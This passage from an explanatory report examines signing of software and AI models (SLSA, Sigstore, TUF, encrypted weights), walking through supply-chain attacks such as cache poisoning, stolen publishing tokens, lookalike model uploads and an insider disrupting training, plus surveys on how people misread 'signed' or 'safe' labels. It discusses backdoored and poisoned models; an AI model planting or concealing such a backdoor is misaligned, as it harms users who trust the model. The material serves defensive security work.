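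The TanStack attackers' code was running inside the repository, so they did not need to impersonate it. Level 3 requires a build system to prevent one build from placing false entries in a cache that another build uses. This rule alone would have stopped the attack at its second step, because the attackers' code reached the release workflow only through the shared cache. Level 3 also forbids giving a build access to the credentials that sign its provenance, which would have stopped the third step.

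SLSA has an interest in showing that its specification would have worked, but the sequence of the attack supports its argument. SLSA also concedes that Level 3 has limits. The specification does not cover the unsafe setting that let an outsider's code run with the project's permissions, and attackers could use the same setting to steal other credentials. Level 3 also still requires trust, because developers who want to reach it on GitHub have to use a shared workflow instead of writing their own, and everyone then has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

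Careful users sometimes check that an attestation names the builder they expect. The malicious TanStack packages would have passed this check, because they came from the expected builder, repository and workflow. A better warning sign was that both workflow runs that published them ended in failure. The standard tools for checking SLSA attestations don't check the outcome of a run. An alert for packages published by failed runs could have shortened the attack, though a more careful attacker could have let the run finish successfully.

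If the package builds reproducibly, rebuilding it independently on separate machines can also expose such an attack, because the clean build would lack the malicious code. This is the software counterpart of re-deriving a converted model. Rebuilding would help less if attackers used a poisoned cache to alter a training program, because the finished model's signature could still list the correct workflow and nobody could easily produce a clean copy for comparison.

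### More attacks of the same kind

Attackers repeated the method on June 1, 2026. They hijacked an automated build system and released compromised versions of 32 Red Hat npm packages with valid SLSA attestations, as Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) reports. The same campaign hit 57 more packages two days later. Red Hat said the attack had not affected its official products.

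GitHub, which also runs npm, responded with changes to both npm and GitHub Actions. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) described these changes in late July. The attacks continued. A month later, attackers published ten malicious versions of the tool OpenAPI React Query Codegen, and Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found valid provenance on all ten.

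### The Ultralytics attack

A case closer to AI models involved Ultralytics, which uses PyPI to distribute its popular software for training and running computer vision models. In December 2024, attackers published four malicious versions in two rounds, all of which mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

In the first round, the attacker poisoned the cache that the project's build workflow used, much as the TanStack attackers did 17 months later. The public source code stayed clean because the malicious code entered during the build. Both malicious releases, versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, had valid attestations. According to PyPI's records, cited in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024), version 8.3.41 was available for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42 appeared three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed and was available for one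 hour.

The second round, versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, followed about 36 hours later. This time the attacker used an access token that Ultralytics had not revoked, possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. These versions had no attestations.

Glenn Jocher, the head of Ultralytics, said that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, disagreed, pointing out that in the first round the project's own workflow had produced valid attestations, which PyPI had verified correctly. Trail of Bits helped build PyPI's attestation system and so has a stake in its reputation, but the attestations are public and support Woodruff's account. They correctly recorded which workflow published the packages, but they were not designed to show whether the files in the workflow's cache were safe.

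Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had already warned about this weakness. Users can notice that a workflow relies on an untrustworthy component by reading its instructions, but they can't inspect a build cache to see whether somebody has poisoned it.

### How attestations helped the investigators

The attestations helped investigators of the Ultralytics attack. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, the attestations showed that the first malicious versions were published through the project's workflow, not with a stolen token. This narrowed the search considerably, because the malicious code had to be in the source repository or enter during the build. The signed timestamps and the exact source version then helped confirm that the attacker had poisoned the cache.

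The missing attestations were just as informative in the second round. The releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository, so someone had evidently published them another way. This led investigators to the old token.

None of this stopped the malware from running. The first warnings came from a user who noticed that the package on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and from another whose processor was running at 100%. Installation tools could have blocked the second round automatically if they had required an attestation from Ultralytics, but they didn't check for one. A missing attestation was also hardly suspicious at the time, because only about 9% of the 360 most-downloaded packages had one for their latest release.

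*Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) bases its case for signing on emergencies. On ordinary days, a signature check has no visible benefit. Many projects already record the digest of each package they use, which shows that a package hasn't changed since the project first recorded it, but not that the first copy was genuine. If somebody swaps a package on a download server, a signature check can reject the false copy even for a new user, who has no earlier digest to compare it with.

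Google (2025) hopes that signed records will eventually automate much of the work of responding to a compromised model. The Ultralytics case suggests that such records could help investigators trace a malicious release faster. They would still have to find out what the model does, which is harder than comparing a package with its public source code.

### How trust in a signer fails

In the TanStack and Ultralytics attacks, the signer was honest but the build system was compromised. Trust in a signer can also fail in other ways. The table shows whether the signature would match the identity the user expects, and whether isolated builds, as in SLSA Level 3, would stop the attack.

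| What goes wrong | Does the identity match? | Would isolated builds stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the signer's identity | Yes | No, if the thief can change the source code |
| An attacker compromises the build system | Yes | Often |
| An insider sabotages the work | Yes | No, if the insider can change the data or code |
| The publisher is dishonest | Yes, if the user trusts that publisher | No |
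| A stranger uses a similar name | No, if the user checks for the right one | No |

**Stolen identity.** In September 2026, an attacker took over the account of a developer who maintained dforge-mcp, a package that connects AI systems to outside tools. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the attack, based on an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. The attacker changed three lines of the release workflow so that any change to the main code would start it. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without anyone's involvement.

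The first malicious version broke the package's installation. The second, which remained the latest version for nearly 36 minutes, contained a program that gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine. The program ran only when a user started the package's server, so people who installed the package without starting the server were not affected.

The package had a valid attestation, which correctly listed the attacker's change as its source. CloudSEK found no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in GitHub or npm: "Every action in this report is an authorised action taken with a stolen key." Isolating the builds would not have helped, because the attacker could edit the source code directly. SLSA has a separate set of levels for source code, which record whether a project required review of each change. A user who required evidence of a second person's approval might have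 rejected this release.

Sigstore normally limits the damage from a stolen login token because the resulting certificate expires after about ten minutes, but this protects users only if the verification tool enforces the expiry correctly. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, describes a flaw that would have let someone with a single stolen token keep making signatures that Sigstore's tools accepted long after the certificate had expired. Chainguard found the flaw with the help of AI and reported it on November 22, 2026. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, and the flaw became public on December 3.

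Registries can also make mistakes about who is allowed to publish. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in npm's trusted publishing that exposed more than 1,500 packages with a total of 10 million downloads. The 1,500 figure counts packages at risk, not packages known to have been attacked.

**Malicious insider.** The best-known case of an insider interfering with AI training occurred at ByteDance, which said it had dismissed an intern in August 2024 for maliciously disrupting model training. Wu (2024), in *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training*, relays a report from the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated resources and used a vulnerability connected with Hugging Face to insert harmful code into models that ByteDance employees shared. Training became unstable,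 and one technical team could not work out why.

Rumors put the losses at tens of millions of dollars and the number of affected graphics processors at over 8,000. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated" and said that its large models were unaffected, according to Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024). The company later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company also demanded a public apology and said the tampering took place in June and July. These are allegations, and the former intern did not immediately respond when Mo and Goh (2024) asked for comment.

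The case did not involve a signed release, and the alleged aim was to disrupt training rather than plant a backdoor. But it suggests that a junior employee could interfere with training for weeks while colleagues struggled to find the cause, even though training was visibly going wrong. An insider who planted a backdoor would try to keep training looking normal, so colleagues would have less reason to investigate before the company signed the model.

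**Similar name.** In April 2026, OpenAI published its privacy-filter model on Hugging Face. In early May, attackers uploaded their own privacy-filter under an account called Open-OSS, using a copy of OpenAI's description. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Hugging Face attack* reports that the fake became the site's top trending model within about 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads, although the attackers had probably inflated this number. The fake included a program that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data. HiddenLayer identified the malware on May 7, and Hugging Face disabled the page soon afterward.

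A user who required a signature from OpenAI's account would have rejected the copy. But if the attackers had signed it with their own account, people who mistook the page for OpenAI's might have copied the expected identity from that page, and the check would have passed.

**Dishonest publisher.** A publisher who intends harm from the start doesn't have to steal anything, and signature checks don't protect a user who trusts that publisher. No model publisher is known to have signed a backdoored model on purpose, but makers of Windows malware have for years obtained certificates to sign their malware.

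### Measurements of signed malware

Windows programs can carry a signature backed by a certificate from a commercial authority, which is supposed to check the buyer's identity. *Issued for Abuse* (2018) found that by 2017 malware authors were mostly buying these certificates on a stable black market, from sellers who had obtained them for abuse. Earlier studies had found that most certificates on signed malware had been issued to legitimate developers and later compromised.

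The researchers collected recently signed malware and compared it with the certificates for sale. They inferred that five of the certificates in their samples had probably come from one of the sellers they were watching. Five direct links is a small number, and the figures are almost a decade old, so the market may have changed.

The shift from stolen keys to bought certificates means that verifiers may get no warning. A well-known company whose key is stolen has a reason to look for misuse and warn its users, but if a criminal buys a certificate in the name of an unknown firm, there may be no honest owner to notice. Sigstore certificates are free, so a criminal wouldn't need to buy one on the black market.

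These measurements describe how malware came to be signed, so they don't show how likely a signed program is to be malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 malicious programs, 1,000 of them signed, and 1 million signed programs in total. Then 10% of malware is signed, but only 0.1% of signed programs are malware. To calculate the second percentage for AI models, somebody would have to scan a representative sample of signed models with a tool that reliably finds backdoors, and no such tool exists.

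## Old and withdrawn models that still verify

A model that passes a signature check today will still pass in ten years, even if its developer has since found a backdoor and deleted the model. The check, Verify(public key, M, σ), uses only a public key, a manifest M and a signature σ, so its result doesn't depend on the date or on whether a newer version exists.

### Why a signature never goes out of date

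An old Sigstore signature can still verify after its short-lived certificate expires, because the tool compares the certificate's dates with the time of signing, not the time of the check. The certificate's expiry therefore doesn't withdraw the model.

A log entry proves that somebody signed a certain manifest at a certain time, but it doesn't show that the model is current. When the developer signs version 2, the log gains a second entry and keeps the first. A verifier who works offline uses the proof stored beside the version 1 files and never sees the later entry.

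The OMS format was not designed to order versions. The documented command for checking a Sigstore signature does not let the user specify which version they want. OpenSSF's launch announcement gives examples of details the working group hoped to add later: model version, training data sources, hardware and compliance attributes, but not an expiry date or a withdrawal notice. A developer can write "version 2" in a signed file, but the tool only hashes that file. CoSAI leaves the response to a compromise to each user's trust policy.

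Revoking the signer's key is a poor way to withdraw one model. A proposal on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) would have each revocation include the date when the key was last known to be safe. Signatures with a trusted timestamp before that date could remain valid, and the owner would re-sign any later genuine releases with a new key. This separates a thief's releases from the owner's. The proposal doesn't help when the owner signed a bad model with a key that nobody stole, because revoking the key would reject the owner's good models too.

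### An example: version 1 on a mirror

Suppose a developer releases version 1 of a model on June 1. On June 11, the developer learns that version 1 contains a backdoor, deletes that version and releases version 2. A mirror, a server that carries copies of another site's files, keeps serving version 1. Its operator may be malicious or may have stopped updating it.

In a rollback attack, a hospital that already runs version 2 sets up a new server and downloads the model from the mirror, which supplies version 1 as the latest release. In a freeze attack, a bank that runs version 1 asks the mirror for updates, and the mirror reports none. A school that has never used the model also downloads version 1. All three will see "Verification succeeded" if they check the developer's signature.

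### How The Update Framework handles the example

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for distributing software updates safely. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF treats the files it distributes as opaque, so they could be models. The Update Framework's *Security* states the most relevant principle here: "Trust should expire if it is not renewed."

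A TUF publisher signs four small files, each under a separate role with its own keys. This is how they might look in the example, with invented lifetimes:

| Signed file | Contents | June 10 | June 11 | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys allowed to sign each file | Version 1 | Version 1 | 1 year |
| Targets | The digest of each available model | Version 1, lists model 1 | Version 2, lists model 2 | 90 days |
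| Snapshot | The version and digest of the targets file | Version 1 | Version 2 | 30 days |
| Timestamp | The version and digest of the snapshot | Version 10 | Version 11 | 1 day |

The publisher withdraws model 1 by leaving it out of the new targets file. An automated process signs a new timestamp every day, even if nothing else has changed.

The hospital's update program has already recorded version 11 of the timestamp file. If the mirror supplies version 10, the program rejects it because version numbers may never go down. If the mirror supplies the current timestamp file with the old snapshot, the snapshot's digest will not match the one in the timestamp file. An old targets file would not match the current snapshot, and the old model would not match the current targets file.

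The bank's program has received nothing newer than timestamp 10, so the version rule doesn't help. But timestamp 10 expires on June 11, after which the program can no longer accept it and can warn of a possible freeze attack.

The school's program has no earlier records to compare. It comes with a trusted copy of the root file, which lets it recognize the publisher's keys, and otherwise it relies on the expiry date. In the hours before timestamp 10 expires, it would still accept version 1. A mirror can therefore mislead a new user for at most the lifetime of the timestamp.

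TUF only detects these problems. The update program has to determine the response, including whether the bank should stop running the copy of version 1 on its disk. TUF also doesn't protect someone who downloads a model by hand and checks only its OMS signature.

### What a thief of each key could do

Separate keys limit the damage from a theft. Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues (2014), in *PEP 480*, analyzed the consequences for PyPI. The table applies their analysis to the example, assuming that the thief also controls the mirror:

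| Stolen keys | What the thief could do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Present version 1 as current to the bank and the school until snapshot 1 expires on July 1 |
| Snapshot | Nothing without the timestamp key |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Continue the deception until targets file 1 expires on August 30 |
| Targets | Nothing without the timestamp and snapshot keys |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Get users to install any model |
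| Root | Replace all the other keys, then do the same |

The hospital is safe in the first four cases because its program has a record of the newer snapshot. Nesbitt writes that a freeze attack fails once the timestamp signatures expire. That is true if the attacker is a mirror without keys, but a thief with the timestamp key can sign new timestamps and continue the attack until one of the other files expires.

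The row for the targets key depends on what the snapshot records about the targets file. The snapshot in the example records the file's digest, but TUF also lets publishers record only its version number. In that case, a thief with the targets key could make a false targets file with the expected number, and a user's program would accept it.

The publisher can require several keys for any role. If the root file needs signatures from three of five keys, a thief with two can't change it. To replace a stolen key, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that omits it. A program that has been offline for years can catch up by downloading every root file since its last update and checking each one's signatures against the keys listed in the previous file. If a thief has enough root keys to sign a root file, users need a trustworthy new root file from another source.

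A publisher that wants to withdraw models quickly has to keep some keys online, where they are easier to steal. Python's *PEP 458* describes a design for PyPI in which administrators can withdraw a package with one online key. But the design also allows that key to sign the snapshot and the timestamp, so an intruder who takes over the server holding it could sign malicious packages. *PEP 480*, which was proposed in 2014 and is still a draft, would have developers sign their own packages with keys that PyPI doesn't hold.

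### BlackLotus: a fixed program that attackers could still use

Windows computers have had this kind of rollback problem. Secure Boot, a firmware feature, runs a startup program only if the program has a trusted signature and isn't on a list of forbidden programs. In January 2022, Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows startup programs, but the old copies still had valid signatures. Malware called BlackLotus brings its own copy of an old program and uses the flaw to take control before Windows starts.

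When the security company ESET analyzed BlackLotus in March 2023, 14 months after the flaw was fixed, the vulnerable programs were still not on the forbidden list. WeLiveSecurity's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) confirms the malware advertisement's claim that the flaw affected hundreds of startup programs still in use.

Microsoft explains that the firmware doesn't have enough memory to list the digests of more than ten years of Windows boot managers, the programs that load Windows. In May 2023, Microsoft added a few to the firmware's block list and blocked others with a separate Windows policy. In April 2024, it introduced a broader measure that rejects every boot manager signed under a certificate from 2011. A later update added a version number to the firmware, and a new boot manager won't run if its own number is lower, much as a TUF program rejects an old timestamp.

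These measures can also stop legitimate systems from starting. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) warns that old recovery drives will no longer work and that some virtual machines will fail to start. Once applied, the revocations can't be undone while Secure Boot is in use, even by reformatting the disk. The protections are therefore off by default. The page's June 2026 update gave no date for making them compulsory, more than four years after Microsoft fixed the flaw.

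An attacker needs administrator rights or physical access to install BlackLotus, so the delay is less alarming than it sounds. The memory limit would hardly matter for models, since a million SHA-256 digests take up only 32 megabytes. But withdrawing a model can break the systems that depend on it, so their operators may postpone the change, as Windows users can.

### Withdrawn models that stayed in circulation

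In April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia published the language model WizardLM-2 and removed it within hours. The team said it had "accidentally missed" a required safety test. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* relays a report that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve every model before publication.

By then several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI was already offering it to customers, and its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes the tests it ran after the withdrawal. OctoAI listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so someone searching for WizardLM-2 by name could have missed it.

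WizardLM-2 came out a year before the first stable version of the OMS signing library. If Microsoft had signed the model with a similar tool, every unmodified copy would still pass verification. The signature would correctly identify Microsoft as the publisher, but it would not show that Microsoft had withdrawn the model or skipped a test.

A more recent case is Mage-Flow, a family of Microsoft image models that ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) dates to July 22, 2026. Microsoft later removed the main repository from Hugging Face. A user had downloaded a copy around July 30 and uploaded it again, as the license allows. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* describes this copy as byte-for-byte identical and warns that "re-hosting adds no safety review". The page gives no reason for the removal, so the removal is not evidence that Microsoft found a fault.

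The Mage-Flow copy comes with a list of digests made by the same person who uploaded the copy. Downloaders can therefore use the list to detect a damaged file, but not to confirm that Microsoft released these weights. The entry for the exact version of Microsoft's repository is still a placeholder. A signature from Microsoft would settle whether the copy is genuine, even if Microsoft no longer wanted people to use it.

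### Recalling derived models

Deleting version 1 from the TUF targets file has no effect on fine-tuned or quantized models made from it, unless the same publisher also lists them. If the publisher doesn't list a derived model, only that model's signer or the site that hosts it can withdraw it.

Both Microsoft models have such descendants. Featherless AI's *WizardLM 2 7B abliterated* (2024) lists a version of a smaller WizardLM-2 model with weakened refusals. It was published on May 23, 2024, about a month after the withdrawal. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* offers files repackaged for a popular image-generation program, including an 8-bit version. Both names make the connection to the original model clear, unlike OctoAI's label.

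Signed chains would help the developer of version 1 find the descendants whose makers recorded their inputs. The developer would then have to decide which ones to warn about. A faithful 8-bit copy probably has the same backdoor, while a fine-tuned version may have lost it and a merge may contain only a small share of the affected weights. Recalling every descendant would withdraw some harmless models, and testing each one first would leave the harmful ones in use for longer.

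The reason for a withdrawal also affects which related models should be withdrawn. WizardLM-2 8x22B was a fine-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. Microsoft withdrew it over a missing safety test, which was no reason to withdraw Mixtral. However, a backdoor in Mixtral could have been a reason to withdraw WizardLM-2.

### Pinning a version or requiring the latest one

An organization can pin a model, which means recording its digest and refusing any other file. Pinning keeps out unexpected releases, including malicious ones like those in the TanStack attack, and ensures that the organization uses the files it tested. But a system pinned to version 1 also rejects version 2, so it keeps using version 1 even if that version has a backdoor.

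The organization can keep the pin and have a separate program check for withdrawal notices. When one arrives, staff test the new version and update the pin. The backdoored version remains in use until they finish, unless they shut the system down first.

Requiring proof that a version is current avoids this delay but depends on a live service. If timestamps expire after one day, a two-day failure of the publisher's signing system would stop users from installing any model, even a good one. Thirty-day timestamps would tolerate that failure, but a mirror could then present an old version as current to new users for up to 30 days. A computer with no internet connection needs somebody to bring it new timestamps, and a computer whose clock is wrong may reject a valid timestamp.

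Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and says it addresses a fairly narrow threat. BlackLotus shows that attackers do use old signed files when they can. But daily signatures are harder to justify for a model that changes once a year and runs on an isolated machine than for one that a company downloads automatically.

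Mandatory freshness checks also give publishers power over users. If software refuses to load a model without a current signature, the publisher can disable an old version to sell a new one, or disable it unintentionally by going out of business. A researcher may need version 1 to repeat an experiment or study its backdoor. Microsoft advised makers of other operating systems to let users choose when to apply one of the BlackLotus protections.

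### Encrypted weights that need renewed permission

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard that gives model developers this kind of control. Under the standard, the customer receives encrypted weights and can decrypt them only with a key from a separate service. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes an OPAQUE executive as saying that the standard "protects the model from the customer".

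The developer and the operator of the key service first sign a manifest that identifies the weights and the software approved to run them. The customer's software, running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), requests a single-use challenge from the service and returns signed evidence, tied to that challenge, of which program is running. If the program is on the approved list and the other checks pass, the service encrypts the key so that only that running copy of the program can decrypt it.

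Permission to run the model is temporary. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by the same executive, explains that the software must renew this permission at set intervals or stop serving the model and erase the key. A developer who found a backdoor in version 1 could therefore refuse renewals, and compliant customers would stop running that version within one interval. The standard can also link the encrypted weights to an OMS signature, so the customer can check both who made the model and whether they may still use it.

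The public demonstration uses simulated hardware evidence and a placeholder key, so its 91 successful tests check only the program's logic. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. Even on real hardware, an approved program with an export function could leak the weights, and stealing a key, as in the WireTap attack, would defeat the hardware check.

The scheme can't recall open weights, because people download them unencrypted. Even if the developer in the example released an encrypted version 2, the mirror could keep serving version 1, and anyone could run it without contacting the key service.

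## Surveys and documents: reading "signed" as "safe"

A user who sees "Verification succeeded" may conclude that the model is safe to run, even though the tool has checked only who signed the files and whether they have changed since. No known published study has tested what people infer from a signature on an AI model. The closest evidence comes from surveys about other security marks, such as the padlock in web browsers, and from interviews with people who sign ordinary software.

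### The browser padlock

Web browsers have displayed a padlock icon since the 1990s. It means the browser has an encrypted connection to the site at the address shown, so nobody along the way can read or alter the data. A fraudulent site can also have a padlock, including a phishing site that imitates a real one to steal passwords.

Google decided to replace the padlock in its Chrome browser with a neutral symbol. According to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, the company did so because only 11% of participants in its research understood the icon correctly and because most phishing sites also use encrypted connections.

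The 11% figure appears in a survey by three Google employees. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), in *It builds trust with the customers*, questioned 1,880 adults in the United States who had used Chrome in the past week. Each person looked at a picture of an unfamiliar web shop and rated how trustworthy it seemed. At the end, everyone saw the padlock and chose its meanings from a list:

| Meanings chosen | Share of respondents |
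|---|---|
| A secure connection and nothing else | 11% |
| A secure connection and other protections | 59% |
| Only other protections, such as protection against phishing | 30% |

The 11% is a strict measure, since 70% of respondents knew that the padlock had something to do with the connection. Most of them went wrong by also choosing meanings it doesn't have. Some may not have been wrong, because one of the choices was that the website is secure, which could mean only that the connection is secure. But 51% thought the padlock meant it was safe to enter data on the site, which isn't true of a phishing site.

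Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* also reports that only 5% of UK adults understand the icon.

The padlock also affected what people said they would do. The survey software randomly showed each person the same shop with a padlock, a neutral icon or no icon. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with an order, compared with 53% for the neutral icon and 50% for no icon. Among the people who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

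More precise wording may not prevent this. Respondents next saw a Chrome panel stating that the connection was secure. Among those who had noticed the padlock was missing, the share willing to order rose by about 60 percentage points, to 78%. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues welcome this effect because it reassures customers of legitimate shops, and recommend making such panels easier to find. Part of the increase is reasonable, since nobody should send a card number over an insecure connection. But the panel gave no information about whether the shop was honest, since a fraudulent shop could have had the same one.

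People may pay less attention to such marks when they aren't being surveyed about them. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which every participant entered a password on a banking site even though the padlock was missing. They also cite a 2019 study in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when the browser showed signs of a secure connection. Ignoring a missing mark would matter for models too, since an attacker can delete a signature.

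The comparison with model signatures is imperfect, because someone who verifies a model on the command line usually has technical training and has to specify which signer to accept, while a web user sees the padlock without doing anything. NVIDIA's catalog is more like the browser, because it shows a "Signed" badge on a model's page before the user has checked anything.

### A setting called "safe_mode"

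One survey did involve people who work with AI models, though it tested a loading option and not a signature. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues recruited 62 people through social media and professional contacts, 53 of whom had loaded or shared models. The invitation didn't mention security. Participants saw short programs that loaded a shared model and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each one.

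Two of the programs used Keras, a popular library for building models, and differed only in whether an option called safe_mode was on. Another two used the PyTorch library and differed in an option called weights_only. Both options restrict what a model file can do when it loads.

| Option | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about hidden code, off | Worried about hidden code, on |
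|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe_mode (Keras) | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| weights_only (PyTorch) | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Some of the added comfort was justified, because both options block known attacks. But Digregorio and colleagues found several ways to run hidden code in Keras with safe_mode on. When they discussed the flaws with Google's security team, the team told the researchers not to rely on the option for that level of protection and conceded that safe_mode was "maybe a poor name". Keras has since fixed the flaws.

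The word "safe" may explain why the Keras option reassured people more. The survey can't establish this, because the libraries differ in other ways and participants learned that the PyTorch option required them to obtain some code separately. The exact figures are also uncertain, because the survey had only 53 participants, who were not a random sample.

Digregorio and colleagues also asked about model hubs that scan uploaded files, and 39 of the 53 respondents said using one would make them more comfortable. The researchers then uploaded harmless demonstrations of their attacks to Hugging Face, with its permission. Hugging Face labeled two of them "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their file format. A "Signed" badge could mislead people even when it is accurate, because an attacker can sign a malicious model.

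A similar experiment could directly test how people interpret signatures. Researchers could show people the same model page with no badge, a badge reading "Signed", or a badge reading "Files unchanged since NVIDIA signed them", then ask whether they think anyone has tested the model for backdoors. The answers would show whether people read too much into a signature and whether more exact wording helps.

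### Interviews with people who sign software

Security professionals seem less likely to mistake a signature for proof of safety. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 practitioners at 13 organizations. Most were senior, and many worked on security products.

| Practice or view | Participants, out of 18 |
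|---|---|
| Sign their final products | 18 |
| Sign the output of their build systems | 14 |
| Check signatures on software from outside suppliers | 3 |
| Check the build system's signature before releasing a product | 2 |
| See a signature as a sign that the maintainer cares about security | 3 |

Ten participants considered signing enough on its own to guarantee provenance, meaning where software came from, but even they mostly didn't check the signatures on the software they used. One explained that a stranger's signature doesn't make the code trustworthy, so the team reviews the code and then one of its members signs it. Others relied on scanning, testing or rebuilding the software from source.

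For this group, the more common problem was that signatures had little effect on decisions. One participant said that if a colleague stopped signing code changes, not much would happen. Another had found no customers who verified the signatures on the company's products. Four participants described signing mainly as a way to satisfy a regulator, a customer or a platform.

Developers with less expertise may read signatures differently. One participant thought most developers didn't understand signing and were happy if they saw a "big green tick". This is one expert's impression, and the study didn't interview those developers. Many participants came from a professional network connected with signing projects, so they probably know more about signatures than most people who download software.

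*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later study, used interviews with 17 practitioners to examine Sigstore. It found that Sigstore removed much of the work of managing keys, but that privacy concerns and difficulty fitting it into existing systems held back adoption. Its list of participants is nearly identical to the earlier study's, so the two probably share most of their interviews and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

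Public complaints about signing tools come from a wider group. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) examines about 3,900 discussions from the GitHub pages of five signing systems, including Sigstore, between November 2021 and November 2025. The team hand-coded 180 of them and had a language model classify the rest. In all, 2,965 concerned usability, and many of these involved verifying signatures or setting the rules for accepting them.

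Two of the complaints concern the expected identity, which a user has to get right for a signature to mean anything. In one, the verification instructions left out the options for entering the expected account and its provider. In the other, the identity in the certificate didn't match the expected one, but the tool gave only a general error, and the user had to turn on detailed diagnostic output to find the cause. Someone who can't tell an identity mismatch from a technical fault may be tempted to skip the check. The number of complaints doesn't show how often these problems occur, because people who verify successfully rarely report it.

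In at least one documented case, a professional expected too much from signed records. The head of Ultralytics said that the 2024 attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing.

### How supporters describe model signing

Organizations that promote model signing often describe it accurately in one passage and make stronger claims in another. The stronger claims could mislead readers, but nobody has measured whether they do. The table below compares statements by CoSAI, Google and NVIDIA with Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) and the machine-learning conference ICML's web page about Meiklejohn and colleagues' paper.

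| Text | Narrower statement | Broader statement |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness | Signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence |
| Google, April 2025 | Users can verify that they have exactly the model its developers created | If the training infrastructure is sound, every user can trust the model |
| NVIDIA | Users can verify a model's origin and integrity | A model that passes the check is trusted |
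| Red Hat | Users can check whether the model has changed since it was signed | Signing helps prevent dataset poisoning |
| ICML page | Publishers can sign models and prove properties of their datasets | Signing proves that models are legitimate |

Google's broader statement is that signing and checking at every step "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", assuming that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. That assumption rules out an intruder in the training system, but not a dishonest developer or an honest one whose training data includes a few hundred poisoned web pages. The statement would be correct if "trust the model" meant only "trust that this is the developer's model", as it does at the start of the post. But the post also presents "can I trust this model?" as the question users need to answer, which is a much broader question.

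In an earlier and more careful post, from October 2023, Google wrote that signing gives users confidence but "cannot answer every question they have about the model". It recommended SLSA provenance for attacks that signing doesn't cover, such as a compromised training process. Google also proposed that hubs put a badge on every signed model to guide users toward them. If the badge didn't name the signer, a stranger's malicious model could get one as easily as a model from a well-known developer.

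NVIDIA's text mostly keeps to origin and integrity, but the description of a diagram makes the broader claim that "the model is trusted" if verification succeeds. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a page for Meta's Llama 3.1. Since NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in the catalog, a valid signature on this one identifies NVIDIA as the publisher. A user who took it for Meta's signature would be wrong, even though Meta developed the model.

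Whether Red Hat's claim about poisoning is true depends on when the poisoning happens. A signed dataset would let a developer detect changes made after signing, but not poisoned text that was already there.

The same post unintentionally shows how little a signature reveals about who made a model. Red Hat has readers download one of IBM's Granite models, sign it with their own account and verify it. Verification succeeds, although the reader had no part in making the model. When the reader then deletes the configuration file, verification correctly fails.

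The ICML page has a technical abstract and a summary for lay readers. The summary makes the strongest claims, though its readers are the least able to check them. It says signing works "in a way that proves they're legitimate" and shows where a model's training data came from. The paper describes more carefully what a signature reveals, and its dataset commitments can't show where an item came from.

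### Signatures and liability

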